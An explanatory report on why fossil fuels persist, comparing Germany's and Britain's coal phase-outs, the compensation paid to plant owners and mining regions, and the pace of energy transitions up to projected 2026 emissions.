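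Germany's solar value factor recovered to 43.6% in the second quarter of 2026, which Modo Energy attributes to a heatwave and high evening prices. Batteries probably contributed little. PVTIME's *German Solar Profitability Facing Pressure From Curtailment and Subsidy Reforms* puts German battery capacity at 29.3 gigawatt-hours by the end of June, about 9% of what the country's panels produced on an average day in spring 2025.

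### Profit instead of cost

In *The Price Is Wrong* (2024), the geographer Brett Christophers rejects the comparison of costs altogether, arguing that investors choose the project with the best expected profit, which may not be the one with the cheapest product. Suppose solar farms cut their costs from $50 to $40 per megawatt-hour, and competition lowers the price they can charge from $54 to $42. Customers pay less, but the profit per megawatt-hour falls from $4 to $2. Solar farms face more competition than oil producers because almost anyone with land and a loan can build one, while few companies own a good oilfield. Electricity prices also swing widely, so banks want a guaranteed price before they lend. Christophers concludes that private investors won't build clean power fast enough even if it is cheap, and that governments should own and build much of it.

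This explains some behaviour better than cost or lock-in does, including the oil companies' preference for oil. It explains less well why solar attracts so much money despite thin margins. The International Energy Agency estimated solar investment at $450 billion for 2025. Pension funds accept low returns if they are steady, and a family that puts panels on its roof needs no profit, only a lower bill. State-owned companies account for much of the investment in China, which fits Christophers's case for building by the public sector.

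### Evidence that history matters

Part of the fossil fuel cost advantage may be a product of earlier research. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues modeled this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Researchers in the model work on whichever technology will pay them more. If fossil fuels have sales of $900 billion and clean energy $100 billion, an invention that saves 1% is worth $9 billion in the first market and $1 billion in the second. Researchers therefore improve fossil fuels, which widens the gap. A carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research can reverse this process. If the two kinds of energy are close enough substitutes, the government can eventually withdraw its support because researchers will prefer clean technology without it. Delay makes the switch more expensive because fossil fuels get further ahead in the meantime.

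Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They counted car-related patents from about 3,400 firms and inventors, classing those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes vary between countries, and each firm depends on a different mix of markets, so firms faced different fuel prices in the same year. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones.

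Fuel prices only partly explained what firms patented. At a given fuel price, firms that already held many dirty patents went on to produce more dirty ones, and firms whose inventors worked near other clean inventors produced more clean ones. A theory based only on cost cannot explain these effects. The patents might partly reflect other traits of a firm, such as its managers' tastes, although the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between firms. Patents also don't show what drivers buy, since they only measure what companies invent.

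Kyle Meng looked for the same pattern in power stations in *Estimating Path Dependence in Energy Transitions* (2016). He used differences in how accessible underground coal was to isolate temporary changes in local supply across parts of the United States. These changes shifted the fuel mix of the next two generations of power stations, and the effect grew stronger. If only current costs mattered, it should have faded once supply returned to normal. Meng's tests suggested that the advantages of scale were the cause. His study is the closest thing to a direct measurement of carbon lock-in, though it covers one country in a period when coal competed with other fuels and dams rather than cheap solar panels.

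### What each explanation predicts

| Case | If only cost matters | If lock-in matters | If profit matters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels in Pakistan | Customers switch once solar is cheaper | The grid and its contracts hold them back | Investors hesitate, but households can still save | Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 |
| American grid connections | Cheap plants open quickly | Rules and wires designed for older plants delay them | Developers drop projects without a secure price | About 2,300 gigawatts were waiting at the end of 2024 |
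| American coal stations losing money | Owners switch them off | Owners keep running them if regulators let customers pay | Owners run them if the loss falls on someone else | Regulated utilities often kept them running |
| Car patents | Firms respond to fuel prices | Firms also repeat their past research | Firms follow expected sales | Fuel prices and past research both mattered |
| German solar farms | Building slows as their power loses value | Favourable rules keep it going | Building continues if the price is guaranteed | Building continued, mostly at fixed prices |

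Pakistan is the hardest case to explain by lock-in. Its solar panel imports, as reported in Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2025*, equal more than a third of the country's power station capacity. Most of the buyers were households, farms and factories trying to avoid expensive grid electricity, and they needed little help from the government. Lock-in still affected who paid, because Pakistan had promised many of its coal and gas stations a fixed income whether or not they ran, and that cost now falls on the customers who remain on the grid.

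A solar farm in the United States can't avoid the grid in this way. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that of the capacity in projects that applied for a grid connection between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was operating by the end of 2024. That figure exaggerates the obstacle because many applications were speculative, and gas projects have to queue for a connection too. But the contrast with Pakistan suggests that lock-in is weakest where a buyer can act without anyone else's permission.

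The coal stations are better evidence of institutional lock-in. In *Used, but How Useful?* (2020), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, found that utilities with captive customers were more likely than independent owners to run coal stations when the market price was below the stations' running costs. A station that takes a day to restart may sensibly run at a loss overnight, but this doesn't explain the difference between owners, since independent stations also take time to restart.

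Cost best explains why fossil fuels persist in long-haul aviation, shipping, and much of steel and cement, where clean methods are still more expensive unless emitters pay for the damage they cause. Cost also explains the use of gas in northern winters. For new electricity supply, fossil fuels are no longer cheaper than the first large share of wind and solar in most countries, and any remaining cost advantage depends on storage and the weather. Existing coal stations persist mostly because of first-degree path dependence, with institutional lock-in where regulation protects owners from losses. For cars, the explanation is shifting from cost to lock-in. Batteries have removed much of the petrol car's cost advantage, but the suburbs that make people drive would remain even if every car were electric.

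## How Germany and Britain closed coal

In 2012 Germany got about 44% of its electricity from coal and Britain about 39%. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station on 30 September 2024 without having paid any owner to close a plant. Germany still got about a fifth of its electricity from coal in 2025, although it had promised more than €4 billion to power companies and €40 billion to mining regions.

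### Germany's coal commission

Germany expanded wind and solar power quickly but was closing nuclear stations at the same time. Buschmann and Oels, in *The overlooked role of discourse in breaking carbon lock-in*, describe how coal remained in use because its defenders presented it as affordable and secure. In June 2018 the government appointed a commission to find an end date for coal, but called it the "Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment", which did not mention coal.

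Geres counts 31 members of Germany's coal commission. Seven came from industry associations, five from science, five from lignite regions, three from environmental groups and three from trade unions. The other eight were four chairs, a Bavarian politician and three non-voting members of parliament. After a final session of about 21 hours, 27 of the 28 voting members approved the report in January 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire. The representative of villages threatened by lignite mining in Lusatia, in eastern Germany, cast the only vote against.

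Each of the larger groups gained something. Environmental groups got a coal exit by 2038 at the latest and the closure of 12.5 of the country's 45.4 gigawatts of coal capacity by 2022. OSW's *Germany* (2019) adds that the government was to consider in 2032 whether to finish by 2035. The regions got €40 billion, and the unions got protection for older workers. Power companies could expect compensation, and industrial customers could expect help with electricity prices.

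Hermwille and Kiyar (2022) conclude in *Late and expensive* that most members cared more about supporting workers and regions than about climate policy. This aim had the support of unions, industry, state governments and parties that feared a surge of far-right populism. Eastern Germany had lost about nine-tenths of its lignite jobs after reunification, so people there had reason to distrust another promise of orderly change.

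### The 2020 law

Germany's parliament passed the coal exit law on 3 July 2020 and kept the 2038 date. The law treated lignite and hard coal differently. Lignite is too wet and bulky to carry far, so the same companies run the mines and the power stations, and the government negotiated with them directly. RWE, in the west, was to receive up to €2.6 billion, and LEAG, in the east, up to €1.75 billion. In return, they accepted closure dates and gave up their right to bring treaty claims.

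Owners of German hard coal stations had to compete for compensation. Each named the payment it would accept to stop burning coal, and the regulator favoured bids that cost least per tonne of CO2 avoided. The first auction, in 2020, closed 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million. This averaged about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the ceiling of €165,000. Owners had reason to bid early because the ceiling fell in later rounds and those who held out risked compulsory closure without payment.

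Agora Energiewende explains that German law strongly protects businesses when their assets lose value, so the government paid partly to avoid long lawsuits. The €40 billion for the regions funds projects such as railways and research institutes over nearly two decades. Older coal workers who lose their jobs can receive monthly payments until they retire.

### The RWE deal and the gas crisis

In October 2022 RWE agreed with the federal and state governments to end lignite power in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, by 2030 instead of 2038. The deal halved the coal that RWE could still dig at one large mine and saved five villages from demolition, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Energiewende*. It did not save a sixth village, Lützerath, and police cleared protesters from it in January 2023.

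Germany was burning more coal at the time because Russia had cut off most of its gas. That July the government let hard coal stations in reserve return to the market, and in September it did the same for five lignite units totalling 1.9 gigawatts (Kędzierski, *Germany*, 2022). The RWE deal also kept two 600-megawatt units open longer. These measures were temporary, and the law had provided for such emergencies. Coal's share of electricity began falling again once the crisis eased.

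### Where Germany stood in late 2026

By September 2026 so many German coal stations had left the market that capacity was well below the legal target for 2029, according to pv magazine's *Bundesnetzagentur hält kein Kohleverfeuerungsverbot für erforderlich* (2026). The regulator therefore did not need to order closures. Clean Energy Wire's *Driven by markets, Germany's coal exit remains on track amid energy crisis* reports that 6.7 gigawatts of hard coal capacity had moved out of the market into a reserve that grid operators can call on, rather than being demolished.

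The 2030 date in the west is less secure because replacement plants are late. The government held its first auction for backup power that autumn, and the winning plants must be ready by November 2031. Andreas Löschel, an economist who advises the government, expects problems in the two winters between the planned end of lignite and the arrival of the new plants. *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland* (Amelang, 2026) reports that the state's premier questioned in November whether the date would hold. Under the 2022 deal, the federal government can keep about 3 gigawatts of RWE's lignite units in reserve until the end of 2033. The government was legally required to review the coal exit by 15 August 2026 but postponed the review to 2027.

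LEAG plans to close its Jänschwalde station in eastern Germany in 2028 and its last units in 2038, according to dpa-AFX's *Energiekonzern Leag sucht für jeden Standort neue Chancen* (2026). The federal government is considering an earlier national coal exit, in 2035, according to Moravanský's *Německá vláda plánuje dřívější odklon od uhlí* (2026).

The backup auction also shows how an incumbent can survive losing its fuel. RWE and LEAG won ten of the eleven awards, all for gas plants, and LEAG will build six units at its old lignite sites. Hansen (2026), in *RWE und LEAG sichern sich Milliardenförderung für neue Gaskraftwerke*, puts the support for all eleven at about €12 billion over 15 years, nearly three times what the two companies were promised for closing lignite. Their existing sites and grid connections gave them a cost advantage. The rules also helped them by requiring plants to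 be able to run for at least ten hours, which favoured gas over batteries. The new plants do not have to be climate-neutral until 2046, so gas could outlast coal by many years.

### Why British coal collapsed

The British government's energy statistics give these shares of the UK's electricity generation:

| | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 39% | 22% | 9% | 1% |
| Gas | 28% | 30% | 42% | 34% |
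| Renewables | 11% | 25% | 24% | 47% |

Measuring from 2012 makes the fall in coal's share look steeper than it was. The share was about 30% in 2011, then rose in 2012 because American power stations had switched to shale gas, which made coal cheap. Some old British stations were also using up the last of their permitted running time.

That limit came from a European air-pollution law. Plant owners could either fit equipment to clean the exhaust or run for at most 20,000 hours from 2008 and close by the end of 2015. They chose to close about 8 of roughly 28 gigawatts. Most of that 8 gigawatts would have closed without any climate policy.

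Between 2012 and 2015, renewables' share of Britain's electricity generation rose by 14 percentage points while coal's fell by 17. In 2016 coal's share fell another 13 points, but renewables did not grow, and gas replaced almost all of the lost coal. Demand for electricity was also falling, which made it easier to do without old power stations.

The switch to gas in 2016 depended on both the carbon price and the price of gas. From April 2013 Britain taxed the carbon in power station fuel on top of the European permit price, a policy known as the carbon price floor. The tax rose from about £5 a tonne of CO2 to £18 in 2015, and with permits at about £4 it brought the total carbon price to £22. Using approximate fuel prices, and assuming 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour for coal and 0.36 for gas, the running costs in 2016 were:

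coal: £18 for fuel + (0.9 × £22) ≈ £38 per megawatt-hour

gas: £24 for fuel + (0.36 × £22) ≈ £32 per megawatt-hour

The switch from coal to gas required both the tax and cheap gas. With only the European permit price, coal would have cost about £22 and gas £25, so coal would have stayed cheaper. With the tax but at 2013 fuel prices, when gas cost about twice as much, coal would have cost about £41 and gas £54.

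Researchers disagree about how much Britain's carbon tax cut emissions. In *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (2022), Marion Leroutier compared Britain with a weighted mix of other European countries and found that its power sector emissions were 20–26% lower on average between 2013 and 2017. She attributed at least 80% of that difference to the tax. In *How effective is carbon pricing?*, Jan Abrell, Mirjam Kosch and Sebastian Rausch predicted how each station would have run without the tax and found that it cut emissions by only about 6% up to 2016. The estimates differ partly because their method mainly captures stations running less, while Leroutier's also includes closures.

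Most of the decline in British coal power had causes other than the government's deadline. In November 2015 the government said it intended to close coal stations by 2025, provided that enough new gas plants could replace them, and it later moved the date to October 2024. The announcement probably discouraged owners from spending money to extend the lives of old stations, but by the time the government put the deadline into law, coal supplied only about 2% of electricity.

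Some coal owners received public support, including capacity payments for being available to generate. At the first capacity auction's price of £19.40 a kilowatt, a 2-gigawatt station would earn about £39 million a year, before a deduction for expected breakdowns. The grid operator also paid three companies to keep coal units on standby in the winter of 2022–23. Drax, once Britain's largest coal station, received billions of pounds in renewable subsidies after converting most of its units to burn wood.

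### What happened to the miners

Britain had lost most of its mining jobs long before it gave up coal power. Miners went on strike against planned pit closures in March 1984 and returned to work a year later without an agreement. About 180,000 people worked in the pits before the strike, and fewer than 20,000 were left when the government privatised the industry in 1994. Power stations replaced much of the lost output with imported coal. By 2015 there were few miners left to defend coal power, which made setting an end date politically much easier than in Germany.

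The speed of the closures hurt the miners badly. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Juan-Pablo Rud, Michael Simmons and colleagues) compared British miners who lost their jobs with similar manufacturing workers. The miners' earnings fell by 80–90% in the first year and had not fully recovered 15 years later. *Twenty Years On* (Christina Beatty, Stephen Fothergill and Ryan Powell, 2007) found that by 2004 new jobs for men had replaced about 60% of the coal jobs lost in the coalfields since the early 1980s. Many other men had moved onto incapacity benefits, so the unemployment figures understated the damage.

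*Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* (2019) describes how German hard coal mining, which once employed more than 600,000 people, declined over 60 years and ended in 2018, when the subsidies stopped. Mining companies largely avoided compulsory redundancies by moving workers between pits and retiring them early. ODI puts aid to North Rhine-Westphalia at about €1.86 billion a year, most of it to help sell German coal to power stations and steelworks. Only about 12,000 hard coal miners remained at the end of 2014, so the aid came to well over €100,000 a year for each job.

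The subsidies gave the Ruhr, the largest mining area, time to build universities and attract other work. But they also kept uncompetitive pits open, and former mining cities such as Gelsenkirchen still have some of the highest unemployment in Germany. The gradual decline seems to have protected miners much better than the places where they lived. The comparison with Britain is imprecise because the two countries' economies also differed in other ways.

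### Cost, speed and durability

Britain cut coal's share of its electricity by 39 percentage points in the 12 years from 2012, while Germany cut its share by about 24 points in 13 years. Germany was slower partly because it shut its remaining nuclear stations over the same period. It also burned lignite, which is so cheap that a modest carbon price would not have made gas cheaper than lignite, as it made gas cheaper than hard coal in Britain.

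Britain's method cost the government less than Germany's, but the public paid through higher electricity prices because generators passed on most of the carbon tax. At its peak, the tax raised about £1 billion a year for the Treasury. The government could have used this money to support coalfields but did not set it aside for that.

Britain would have to build new coal stations to reverse its exit, because the old ones have closed for good. Germany can still bring plants back from reserve. That made its exit look fragile in 2022, but it also let the government deal with a shortage without repealing its coal exit law. Closing coal plants left gas as the main backup in both countries, so both were hit by the price shocks that followed the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

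### Did Germany overpay?

Compensation should cover only the profit an owner loses because of the law. Suppose a station makes a profit of €20 million a year and the law closes it in 2030. If it would otherwise have run until 2038, the owner loses €160 million, ignoring interest. If falling power prices would have closed it in 2032 anyway, the owner loses €40 million.

Hauke Hermann of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, expects the market to end coal power by 2031 or 2032. In Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's coal exit quietly progressing, likely completed by 2032*, he attributes this to the price of European carbon permits. If he is right, a payment based on profits up to 2038 covers several years in which coal plants would have made no profit. But the government made its offers in 2020, before permit prices rose sharply, so some of the overpayment is clear only in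 hindsight.

Better evidence comes from 2022, when RWE gave up as much as eight more years of lignite power without asking for more than the original €2.6 billion. It may have expected support for new gas plants in return, and it gained from keeping two units open during the crisis. Even so, the company cannot have thought those eight years were worth very much.

Vattenfall's Moorburg power station cost about €3 billion and had been open for only five years when it won a place in Germany's first coal closure auction. The auction's price ceiling limited its payment to about €264 million. Vattenfall would not have accepted less than a tenth of the construction cost if it had expected much future profit from the plant. The lignite payments to RWE and LEAG come to about €250,000 per megawatt across their roughly 17 gigawatts, nearly four times the average in that auction. These payments also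 covered costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers, so not all of the gap is overpayment, but RWE and LEAG had no competitors who could offer to close for less.

European officials examined the payments under state aid rules. In its submission *The German coal exit law* (2020), the environmental law group ClientEarth urged them to ask whether compensation for hard coal was needed and whether it changed what owners did. In 2024 Germany and the European Commission agreed in principle that up to €550 million of LEAG's compensation would depend on whether its plants would have stayed profitable without the law. Germany could have reduced the risk of overpaying by setting such conditions from the start.

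Furnaro (2023), in *The last subsidy*, sees the exit plan as continuing Germany's long tradition of delaying the loss of coal's value. But the payments secured a settlement that the companies would not challenge in court. The German government could not rely on the Dutch ruling that coal owners were owed nothing, because it came only in 2022.

### Do closures free permits for others?

European power stations must hold a permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the EU limits the total. If a coal station that emits 5 million tonnes a year closes, its owner no longer needs 5 million permits. Another power station or a steelworks can buy them, so total emissions may not fall. Britain's carbon tax had the same problem while Britain was in the European system.

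A reserve the EU introduced in 2019 reduces this effect. While the surplus of permits is large, the EU withholds permits equal to 24% of the surplus each year, and since 2023 it has cancelled most of those it holds. If a closure adds 5 million permits to the surplus, about three-quarters of them are removed within five years (1 − 0.76^5 ≈ 75%). Once the surplus falls below a threshold, the EU stops withholding permits, and later closures can free permits in full.

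Governments can also cancel permits, and the German law provides for this where the reserve does not absorb them. Cancelling 5 million permits at €80 each would mean giving up €400 million in auction revenue. Germanwatch considers it unclear how much the earlier closure date for western lignite will reduce total emissions. The climate benefit of that deal therefore depends more on the supply of permits than on the closure date.

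### When countries pay

Compensating those affected by coal closures, as Germany did, is common among countries with a lot of coal. In *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues identified 43 countries that had promised to end coal power by a set date and 24 that had compensation policies. Every country with at least 20 gigawatts of coal power and a relatively ambitious promise had such a policy. Britain was one of the countries that promised to end coal power without offering compensation.

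Planned compensation came to about $209 billion worldwide, including $66 billion in Germany. The German figure is a wider count that includes European money and support for workers. Excluding deals in which rich countries fund coal closures in poorer ones, about two-thirds of the money was for regional development, just under a quarter for companies, and only 6% for unemployment benefits and retraining.

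On average, governments planned to pay $37.50 for each tonne of CO2 avoided, which is within the range of recent European permit prices. Nacke and colleagues calculated the avoided emissions by assuming that coal stations would otherwise run until the average retirement age in their country. If half of those emissions would have been avoided anyway because coal was losing money, the real cost would be $75 a tonne.

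They conclude that compensation is essential for a large and rapid exit. Their evidence shows that governments promising such exits nearly always pay compensation, but not that the promises would have failed without it. Britain had about 28 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2010 and lost much of it before setting an end date, so a study of promises largely misses the decline of British coal. Compensation seems most necessary when a government wants to close young or profitable plants quickly, and when mines and power stations support the same towns. It is harder to justify for an old plant that is already losing money, although the plant's workers may still need help.

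China and India have far larger and younger coal fleets. At the same rate per tonne, closing them in time to limit warming to 2°C would require about $2.4 trillion in compensation. Nacke and colleagues warn that expecting such payments could influence whether governments and companies build more coal plants. A company that expects a government to buy out its plant takes less risk in building one. Governments can limit this effect by compensating only plants that already exist when they announce the policy.

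## How fast energy systems have changed

Britain closed its last coal-fired power station 12 years after coal supplied 39% of its electricity and 68 years after its total coal use peaked in 1956. The first figure suggests that a country can change its energy supply much faster than the second does. Much of the disagreement about the speed of energy transitions comes from choices about what to measure and when to start counting.

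### What to time

The measured length of an energy transition depends on whether researchers count from a technology's first use, from when its sales take off, or from when it reaches a set share of the market. France first generated nuclear electricity in 1956. Nuclear stations supplied about 8% of the country's electricity in 1976 and 70% in 1986, so the change took 30 years from first use but about ten from takeoff.

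Sales change faster than the equipment already in use, as with electric cars in Norway. A device that fits existing roads and wires can spread quickly, while a whole system of vehicles, fuel and streets takes much longer. The world changes more slowly than its fastest countries because others start later.

To compare cases on the same basis, researchers often fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

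market share = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (year − midpoint year)))

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. If the ceiling is the whole market, k is the rate at which the odds grow, meaning the new technology's share divided by everything else's share. At 10% of the market the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The time between the two is therefore:

10-to-90 time = ln(81) ÷ k ≈ 4.39 ÷ k

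Electric cars made up about 12.5% of new car sales in Norway in 2014 and 89% ten years later. The ratio of electric to other new cars sold rose from 0.14 to 8.1, a factor of about 57. The natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.04, so the logistic growth rate, k, is about 0.40 a year. At that rate, electric cars take about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of sales.

The curve is unreliable for forecasting while a technology is still small, because nobody knows what share of the market it will eventually reach. Suppose a technology has 5% of the market and is growing by 20% a year. If it will eventually take the whole market, its 10-to-90 time is about 21 years. If it will level off at 10% of the market, its 10-to-90 time, now measured from 1% to 9% of the market, is about 11 years. A technology that stays in a niche can therefore have a shorter 10-to-90 time than one that takes over the market.

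### The 2016 debate

The scientist Vaclav Smil has long argued that energy transitions last generations. He estimates that coal took about 35 years, starting around 1840, to grow from 5% to 25% of the world's energy. Oil took about 40 years from 1915 to make the same gain, and natural gas took about 55 years from 1930.

Benjamin Sovacool's *How long will it take?* (2016) describes ten fast energy transitions. Indonesia moved most of its households from kerosene to gas stoves in about three years. France got almost 40% of its electricity from nuclear power by 1982, eight years after the government adopted its main nuclear building programme. Ontario, Canada, got a quarter of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none by the end of 2014. Sovacool concluded that governments could make future transitions faster than past ones, which were mostly unplanned.

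Smil replied in *Examining energy transitions* (2016) that we can learn little about the world from small or wealthy places. In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (2016), Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet objected that Sovacool's cases had different start dates and scales. They thought his dates left out much of the formative phase, the years of experiment before a technology takes off. Dating the French transition from 1974, for example, omits nearly three decades of state nuclear research. Ontario replaced its coal largely with gas and reactors it returned to service, so it did not have to wait for a new technology to mature.

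Sovacool mostly counted the years a technology took to go from 1% to 25% of its market. If adoption follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100% of the market, that takes about four-fifths as long as going from 10% to 90%. The choice of percentages therefore explains little of the disagreement, and the scale of the change explains much more. Grubler (2012), in *Energy transitions research*, estimated that the two great changes in the world's energy supply, first to coal and steam and then to oil, gas and electricity, took roughly 80 to 130 years to go from 10% to 90%.

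The economic historian Roger Fouquet had reached a similar result for Britain. In *The slow search for solutions* (2010), he used several centuries of data to time transitions separately for heating, power, transport and lighting. On average, new energy sources took more than a hundred years to go from invention to dominance, including nearly fifty years to spread. They usually began with a few customers who would pay extra for a better service, and improved until they were also cheaper. Fouquet doubted that customers would pay extra for a cleaner climate, since each could enjoy it while others paid. He therefore expected low-carbon energy to need government protection, perhaps for decades.

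The critics were right about the comparison, but their argument is less discouraging for solar power than it seems, because solar has already had a long formative phase, from satellites in 1958 to cheap panels in the 2010s. A country that installs solar now can skip those years, as Ontario did with its reactors. But the world has to replace far more equipment than Ontario did.

### How fast clean power has grown

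Aleh Cherp, Vadim Vinichenko and colleagues fitted S-curves to national wind and solar data in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021). They measured the fastest growth rate in each country where growth had stopped accelerating. In the median country, onshore wind gained at most 0.8% of total electricity supply a year, and solar 0.6%. In half of the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, wind must gain more than 1.3% of global electricity supply a year, and solar more than 1.4%.

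They also found that countries which started later moved through the early stages sooner but did not reach a higher top speed. If wind and solar together gained 1.4% of supply a year, they would take about 57 years to go from 10% to 90%.

Solar has since grown much faster. WTOP News' *Renewable energies overtook global electricity demand last year* (2026) reports Ember's finding that solar met three-quarters of an 849 terawatt-hour rise in electricity demand in 2025. Solar's growth that year equalled about 2% of the world's electricity, more than three times the median national peak. Over half of the growth was in China, so many countries remain well below this rate. But the peak measured in 2021 was not a lasting limit, since panel prices then fell sharply. Wind's growth, at about 0.6% of the world's electricity, was still less than the pathways required.

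### How fast fossil fuels have declined

Rapid growth in clean power cuts emissions only if fossil fuels shrink. *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline required for the 1.5°C target* (Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) draws on 147 episodes and pledges of fossil fuel decline in 105 countries and regions between 1960 and 2018. Many were in small countries, where closing a few power stations can transform the national figures, so the paper focuses on 43 cases in larger systems.

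In half of the 1.5°C pathways, coal in Asia falls faster than in any of those 43 cases. The declines in the other half, and in many pathways for coal and gas elsewhere, have precedents only where countries replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because they feared for their energy supply. Several countries did this after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when they cut their use of oil in power stations.

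This is strong evidence that fast decline is rare but weaker evidence that it is impossible, because for most of the period governments had little reason to give up coal and no cheap replacement for it. The oil cases suggest that a large country can move quickly when it has a substitute and an urgent reason to use it. But those cases involved replacing one fuel in one sector, often with another fossil fuel, which is a much smaller change than the climate pathways require.

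### Addition or substitution

In *Energy transitions or additions?*, the sociologists Richard York and Shannon Bell (2019) argue that the familiar history of wood giving way to coal, and coal to oil, confuses a fuel's share of energy use with the amount used. Coal supplies a far smaller share of the world's energy than it did in 1900, but the world burns many times more of it. In their view, past "transitions" were additions, and growth in renewables will not end fossil fuel use unless governments also suppress it.

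Whale oil is one of Unruh's examples of an energy source that disappeared, but York (2017), in *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, points out that whalers killed more whales in the 20th century than before. Their ships ran on fossil fuels, and they sold the oil for products such as margarine.

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that energy sources both compete with and depend on one another. Coal mines needed timber to hold up their tunnels, and around 1900 British mines used more of it than the country had burned as firewood in the mid-18th century. Oil likewise depended on coal, because wells, pipelines and cars needed steel, and steelmakers used coal.

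In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), York estimated that across most countries over about 50 years, each extra unit of energy from other sources displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy. In electricity, it displaced less than a tenth. But nearly all the non-fossil electricity in that period came from dams and nuclear stations, which countries often built to meet rising demand. The estimate may not apply where solar is cheaper than running an existing power station.

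Simple arithmetic also explains why new sources begin as additions. Fossil fuel use falls only when clean energy grows by more than total demand, so:

growth rate clean energy needs = growth rate of demand ÷ clean energy's share

If demand grows by 1% a year and clean energy has 14% of supply, clean energy must grow by more than 7% a year before fossil fuse use falls. At a 50% share, it needs to grow by more than 2%. We would therefore expect a long period in which clean energy adds to fossil fuels rather than replacing them, both early in a successful transition and if no transition ever comes. Fressoz's point about materials holds despite this arithmetic, because making steel and cement for wind farms still burns coal.

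National records show that countries can switch away from fossil fuels. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly reducing their fossil CO2 emissions, up from 22 in the decade before. These 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. The count covers only emissions within each country's borders, so part of the fall could come from countries importing goods they once made.

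### What changed in 2025

Clean electricity generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours in 2025, while demand rose by 849. Fossil generation therefore fell by 38 terawatt-hours, or 0.2%. China and India, which had driven much of the earlier growth in fossil generation, each cut it by 56 terawatt-hours, according to WTOP News. It must therefore have risen by about 74 terawatt-hours in the rest of the world.

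Total energy demand was still growing, and the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity met about 40% of the growth. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports that clean power added more energy than any other single source. The two findings are consistent because coal, oil and gas together can grow by more than clean power even if none of them does alone.

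The IEA estimates that emissions from burning fossil fuels rose by 185 million tonnes in 2025, and attributes about half of the increase to unusual temperatures and to shortfalls in wind and hydropower. It also calculates that solar, wind, nuclear, electric cars and heat pumps added since 2019 avoided more than 35 exajoules of fossil fuel use in 2025, about 7% of the total. Two-thirds of the avoided fuel was coal and less than a tenth was oil.

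The IEA's estimate of avoided fuel depends on an assumption about how much fossil fuel people would have burned without the new equipment. If cheap solar power also encouraged people to use more electricity, it avoided less fuel. Applying York's historical ratio of a quarter would reduce the estimate from 35 exajoules to about 9, although that ratio is probably too low for recent solar and wind.

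### The 2026 fall in emissions

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4% to 38.2 billion tonnes, the first annual fall since the pandemic in 2020. It projects that total CO2 emissions will still rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of peat fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia. The remaining carbon budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C has fallen to 150 billion tonnes of CO2.

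The projected 0.4% fall is smaller than the uncertainty in the data. CSIRO gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Estimates of emissions growth in 2025 also vary. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.7%, while the Global Carbon Project's data, as reported in We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), show 1.2%. Carbon Brief reports in *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) that new research on how cement absorbs CO2 helped raise estimates of past emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, twice the projected fall.

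In a companion study in *Nature Climate Change*, the project's researchers estimate that additional solar, wind and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026. That is two-thirds of the increase that rising demand would otherwise cause, so the full increase would be about 0.75 billion tonnes. Solar and wind account for 95% of the offset, according to We Demain, and electric vehicles for the rest.

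On these figures, clean technology alone would have left emissions rising by about 0.25 billion tonnes. They are instead on course to fall by about 0.15 billion, and the Iran war probably explains most of the 0.4 billion difference. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the carbon budget, attributes about half of the fall to the war. This fits the calculation if he measures the fall from the level emissions would have reached through rising demand alone, which is 0.9 billion tonnes above the level now expected. The 0.4 billion is a little under half of that gap.

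*Global fossil-fuel emissions set to fall in 2026 amid Hormuz crisis* (Evans, 2026) provides a separate check by comparing the demand the IEA forecast for each fuel before the Strait of Hormuz closed with the demand it forecast afterwards. The last column gives the Global Carbon Project's emissions projections.

| Fuel | Forecast demand before the closure | Latest forecast demand | Projected emissions |
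|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | +0.9% | −2.4% | −1.9% |
| Gas | +2.0% | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| Coal | small fall | +1.2% | +0.6% |

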